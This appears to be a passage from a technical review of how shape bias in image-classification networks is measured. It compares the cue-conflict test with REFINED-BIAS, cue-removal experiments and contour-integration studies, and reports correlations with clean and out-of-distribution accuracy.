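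## Whether the standard test measures the use of shape

If the cue-conflict test measures the use of shape poorly, correlations based on it can mislead in either direction. Random error in a measure makes a real relation look weaker. When only one of two quantities is measured with error, the expected correlation is

**observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability**

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.60 and half of the variation is noise, the expected result is about 0.42.

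Measurement error that depends on a model's quality can also create a correlation between shape bias and accuracy. Suppose a network assigns 30% of cue-conflict images to their shape category and 60% to their texture category, so its shape bias is 0.33. Damage to the network lowers these figures to 24% and 16%, which raises its shape bias to 0.60 even though it now identifies both shape and texture less often. In a collection of networks with different amounts of such damage, shape bias would appear to harm accuracy.

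*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the cue-conflict test and proposes a replacement. The researchers stored the weights of several ResNets at decreasing numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks' clean accuracy fell while their shape bias rose, even though they got steadily worse at recognizing both shape and texture when shown each separately.

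### Three faults in the test

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a network recognizes shapes or textures. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 0.80, as one that recognizes 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

Another problem is that style transfer doesn't mix shape and texture evenly. In one cue-conflict image, elephant texture covers a keyboard so completely that the keyboard's shape is unrecognizable. In another, the texture of a clock hides the shape of a bear. The original test used only source pictures that four networks could classify, but this doesn't guarantee that both cues remain recognizable in the mixed image.

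The test also does not fully separate shape from texture. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy by class on the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on edge images and silhouettes. Accuracy for the shape cue was related mainly to accuracy on edge images and did not track accuracy on silhouettes, so the test may be a poor measure of how networks use an object's overall form. Accuracy for the texture cue was also related to accuracy on the shape images, although a pure texture should contain no information about shape.

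Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A CNN combines evidence from across the image, so the texture category may have an advantage just because it covers a larger area. They also criticize the 2019 test of people, in which participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines. These icons could have nudged participants toward shape when they were unsure.

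The remaining fault is that the test restricts answers to 16 categories. If a network's first three choices for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", the test records "cat" because "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer. The network then gets credit for recognizing a cat. Kim and colleagues found that this restriction raised the average accuracy of CNNs on the cue-conflict images from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

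The restriction raises the shape bias of the standard ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.22, but lowers that of a ResNet-50 trained with large adversarial perturbations from 0.90 to 0.74. It affects rankings less, at least among similar networks. Six of the adversarially trained networks, with l2 budgets from 0.1 to 5, rank in the same order with or without it.

However, a network may fail to recognize the shapes in these images because it depends on texture, rather than because the images are flawed. Such a network should fail to recognize a cat with elephant skin, and the test was designed to detect that failure. Results from people help to separate the two explanations, because if people can't see the shape in an image either, the image is a poor test of whether a network uses shape.

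### Showing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images, 300 in each of 20 categories. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as clock and hourglass, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Most of the source photographs came from the web.

The researchers made each shape image by cutting the object out of its photograph, blurring its interior to suppress texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They made each texture image by rearranging patches of four sizes from inside the object, without its outline. They then removed unsuitable images by hand, but their conclusions were the same without this step.

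The score depends on where the correct category comes in a network's ranking of all possible answers. For N shape images,

**shape sensitivity = (1/N) · (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)**

where r₁ is the rank of the correct category for the first image, and so on. If the correct category comes first for one image, second for another and tenth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. Texture sensitivity is the same calculation for the texture images. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives shape preference, the counterpart of the older shape bias.

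#### What people could recognize

The researchers tested the images on 88 people. Of these, 66 saw the new images and 22 saw the cue-conflict images. Each person answered 100 questions, half about shape and half about texture. The people who saw cue-conflict images had to name both the shape and the texture of each one.

The table below includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people. Like error consistency, it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

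| Images | Cue | Average accuracy (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99 | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87 | 0.80 |
| Cue-conflict | Shape | 78 | 0.73 |
| Cue-conflict | Texture | 42 | 0.29 |

People identified fewer than half of the textures in the cue-conflict images, even when asked directly. This may help explain why participants in 2019 who were told to choose the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. It also makes the human reference value of about 96% harder to interpret, since people may often have chosen the shape because they couldn't identify the texture.

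The participants came first from the researchers' laboratory and then from personal networks, but the differences in accuracy are too large for this to matter much. The choice of categories matters more. Strawberries and cheetahs were included because their surfaces are distinctive, while the cue-conflict test uses cars and boats, whose surfaces are mostly plain metal. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using textures that are easier to recognize.

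#### Differences between ResNet-50s

Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. The four models below show how much the old and new scores can differ. A1 is one of the newer training recipes discussed earlier.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias (cue-conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 76.1 |
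| A1 recipe | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 80.1 |
| DeepAugment | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial training, l2 budget 5 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 56.1 |

The A1 network scores no higher than the standard network on the older measure of shape use, but it is much better at recognizing objects from their contours. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias but the lowest shape sensitivity.

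The fault in the ratio doesn't fully explain the adversarial result. The adversarially trained network's texture sensitivity is only 0.07 below the standard network's, and its shape sensitivity is further below. If the same had happened on the cue-conflict images, its shape bias would have gone down. Adversarial training may make a network ignore the fine detail that carries much of the texture in stylized images. The network could then favor shape when the cues conflict and still be bad at recognizing white contours on a black background.

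Kim and colleagues validated their test by checking that methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised shape preference and that adversarial training did not affect it. The new test met all five of their expectations, including those for training on stylized images (p = 0.018) and for contrastive learning (p = 0.009), neither of which had a significant effect on the older score. But this check assumes that the researchers already know what each method does. If adversarial training does make networks rely more on shape, the older test was right about that method.

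The new test's results also depend on the choice of categories. Including categories without a distinctive shape or texture made the preference scores mixed and statistically insignificant, even for training methods that strongly encourage the use of shape. And because each image contains only one cue, the test compares how well a network recognizes hourglasses from contours with how well it recognizes strawberries from their surface. This isn't quite the same as measuring which cue the network relies on when both are present.

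### Old and new scores compared with clean accuracy

On the cue-conflict images, shape bias correlates with lower clean accuracy among models that differ only in training, and with higher clean accuracy among models that differ only in architecture. On the new images, shape preference correlates with higher accuracy in both cases, and Kim and colleagues conclude that this resolves the contradiction.

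The correlations with clean accuracy below are Pearson coefficients calculated from the study's tables of individual models. They cover 30 of the 32 ResNet-50s and all 20 models with different architectures. Shape bias was measured with the usual 16 categories for the ResNet-50s and from unrestricted answers for the other 20 models.

| Measure | 30 ResNet-50s | 19 of these, without adversarial training | 20 architectures |
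|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias (cue-conflict) | −0.93 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| Shape preference (REFINED-BIAS) | 0.56 | −0.23 | 0.88 |
| Shape sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Texture sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The first and last columns show the pattern Kim and colleagues describe. The middle column is less favorable to their conclusion, because without the adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the new shape preference and accuracy is slightly negative and not significant. The positive correlation of 0.56 therefore depends on 11 closely related networks with low accuracy and low shape preference.

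The results for sensitivity are more robust. Among the ResNet-50s, more accurate networks recognize both shape and texture better, whether or not the adversarial group is included. The preference score doesn't show this because it rises with one sensitivity and falls with the other. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy also rises with both sensitivities among several versions of CLIP and of DINOv2.

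Across architectures, only shape sensitivity rises with accuracy. Shape and texture sensitivity have a correlation of −0.42, which suggests a trade-off but isn't quite significant with 20 models. The three BagNets contribute to this correlation because they recognize textures very well and shapes very badly. Removing them also weakens the correlation with accuracy, from 0.62 to 0.42 for the older score and from 0.88 to 0.75 for the new preference.

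### What the new scores add about OOD accuracy

All these results concern clean accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their scores predict OOD accuracy, so their study can't show that shape makes models robust. Any such test would have to control for clean accuracy, because shape sensitivity is so closely linked to it.

Combining the new sensitivities with Gavrikov and Keuper's shape biases and OOD accuracies allows a rough test on eight ResNet-50s: the standard network, one trained with AugMix, one trained with DeepAugment, and the five adversarially trained networks from the earlier worked example. All values below are rank correlations.

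| Measure | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-C, clean accuracy fixed | ImageNet-R, clean accuracy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias (cue-conflict) | −0.83 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Shape sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Shape sensitivity appears to predict robustness better than the older score does, but its correlations drop to about zero when clean accuracy is held fixed. The older score then has the stronger correlation with accuracy on renditions. Eight networks, five of them from one series, are far too few to settle which measure is better, but the comparison shows that a cleaner measure of shape recognition isn't necessarily a better predictor of robustness.

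A test on more models should not rely on edge images or sketches, because these closely resemble the white contours used to measure shape sensitivity.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs instead of style transfer or drawings. They weakened one cue and measured what share of its accuracy each model kept. A large loss means that the model relied on that cue.

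The researchers disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the contours of individual parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed color by converting the images to grayscale. The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and 20 people took part. Participants chose from written category names instead of icons, so the icons' outlines could no longer influence their choices.

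The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that people and some of the 12 models kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
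| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. They attribute much of the reliance on local shape to training, because a modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same architecture kept when local shape was disrupted.

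The comparison between cues isn't entirely fair, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network whichever cue it normally uses.

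The scores may partly measure general robustness. Across the 12 models, the accuracy a model keeps when local shape is disrupted has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the accuracy it keeps when texture is weakened. Models that keep more accuracy under one change tend to keep more under the other, so it's hard to describe them as relying on shape instead of texture, or the reverse.

In their main analysis, Burgert and colleagues don't compare these scores with accuracy on separate OOD test sets. Such a comparison should be read as cautiously as the one with frequency biases, because each score is already a form of relative robustness.

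They also found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on color, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Even if shape helps with OOD images of everyday objects, that gives little reason to expect it to help in other fields.

#### Texture or local shape?

*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defends the original account of texture bias. Its experiments used simple, tightly controlled images and compared conflicting cues with suppressed cues in the same framework. Standard CNNs consistently favored texture over global shape when the two conflicted. When networks seemed to use shape, they usually relied on local fragments rather than the arrangement of the whole object.

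The two studies disagree less about how networks behave than their titles suggest. In Burgert and colleagues' data, too, shuffling larger pieces of an image reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy only a little, while shuffling small pieces reduced it a great deal. In both studies, the network depends on local information. Whether to call this information "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition, since the contour of an eye can be as small as a patch of fur.

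They disagree more clearly about the cause. *Position* attributes texture bias to architecture more than to data or training. The two ResNet-50s in the table are good evidence that training also matters a great deal, at least for how well a network handles shuffled pieces. This doesn't show that the network learned to use the shape of whole objects, because handling shuffled pieces doesn't require knowing how they were originally arranged.

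### Tests of whole-object shape

If shape makes a model robust because noise and changes of style leave an object's overall form intact, the relevant skill is recognizing that form. Cue-conflict images don't isolate this skill, because a network can choose the shape category after recognizing only a small part of the object, such as an ear.

Wen and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a network that resists style transfer must be using global shape. According to Kim and colleagues, Wen's test measures how a network's sensitivity changes when an image's global shape is degraded. This work is more relevant to what the cue-conflict score measures than to whether the score predicts OOD accuracy.

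A stricter test uses visual anagrams, pairs of images in which the same pieces, arranged differently, depict two different objects. A model can't tell the two images apart from local features alone, so if it recognizes both objects, it must be using the arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to calculate a "configural shape score" for 86 networks. Neither clean accuracy nor the usual shape bias fully explained the differences in score, so the test seems to measure something that neither of them measures.

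Networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape. This is evidence that the score isn't specific to anagrams, but not that it predicts accuracy on noisy images or new photographs. Doshi and colleagues also caution that an image generator produced their anagrams, so the images may cover only some of the ways parts can form a whole.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 1,000 models on objects broken into fragments. To recognize the object, a viewer has to join the fragments into a continuous contour. Most models did barely better than chance, and adding more of the contour helped them much less than it helped people. Only models trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human performance.

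People recognized objects more easily when the fragments had a direction, like short strokes, than when they had none. Models with the same tendency did better on the task, but the tendency was also stronger in models with larger training sets, so training data may be a confounder here too. Models trained on billions of images may have learned to join contours, or may have seen many more drawings and partly hidden objects.

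Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that training models to integrate contours gave them a high shape bias. This supports the older test, since training a skill that clearly involves shape raised the score. Fragmented objects are out of distribution for most models, so the study does relate a shape measure to OOD accuracy in a narrow sense. But the task was built around contours, so success on it doesn't show that the same models would do better on images with fog or noise.

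### Reasons to keep the cue-conflict test

The older test has advantages that a replacement would take years to match. Researchers have used it on hundreds of models, from AlexNet to systems with billions of parameters, and all the large surveys of shape bias and robustness use some version of it. Geirhos and colleagues also published human results for the same images in 2019. Restricting answers to 16 categories introduces distortion, but it lets people and networks choose from the same list. In Kim and colleagues' study, people picked from a given set of categories, while the networks ranked every possible answer.

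The cue-conflict test also measures which cue a network follows when contour and texture disagree. A network may recognize both well when they are shown separately and still follow texture whenever they conflict. Measuring its sensitivity to each cue alone doesn't capture this preference, which matters if an unfamiliar image has a misleading texture, as a painted cat might.

The old and new preference scores agree fairly well outside adversarial training. Their correlation, calculated from Kim and colleagues' tables, is 0.77 across the 20 architectures and 0.48 across the 19 ResNet-50s without adversarial training, but −0.55 when the adversarially trained networks are included. Conclusions that rest mainly on adversarially trained networks therefore depend most on which test is used. These conclusions include the strongest counterexamples to the 2019 claim, in which shape bias rose sharply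 but OOD accuracy did not.

Without any new images, researchers can fix the problem with the ratio by reporting shape decisions and texture decisions as separate shares of all the cue-conflict images, as Hermann and colleagues did in 2020.
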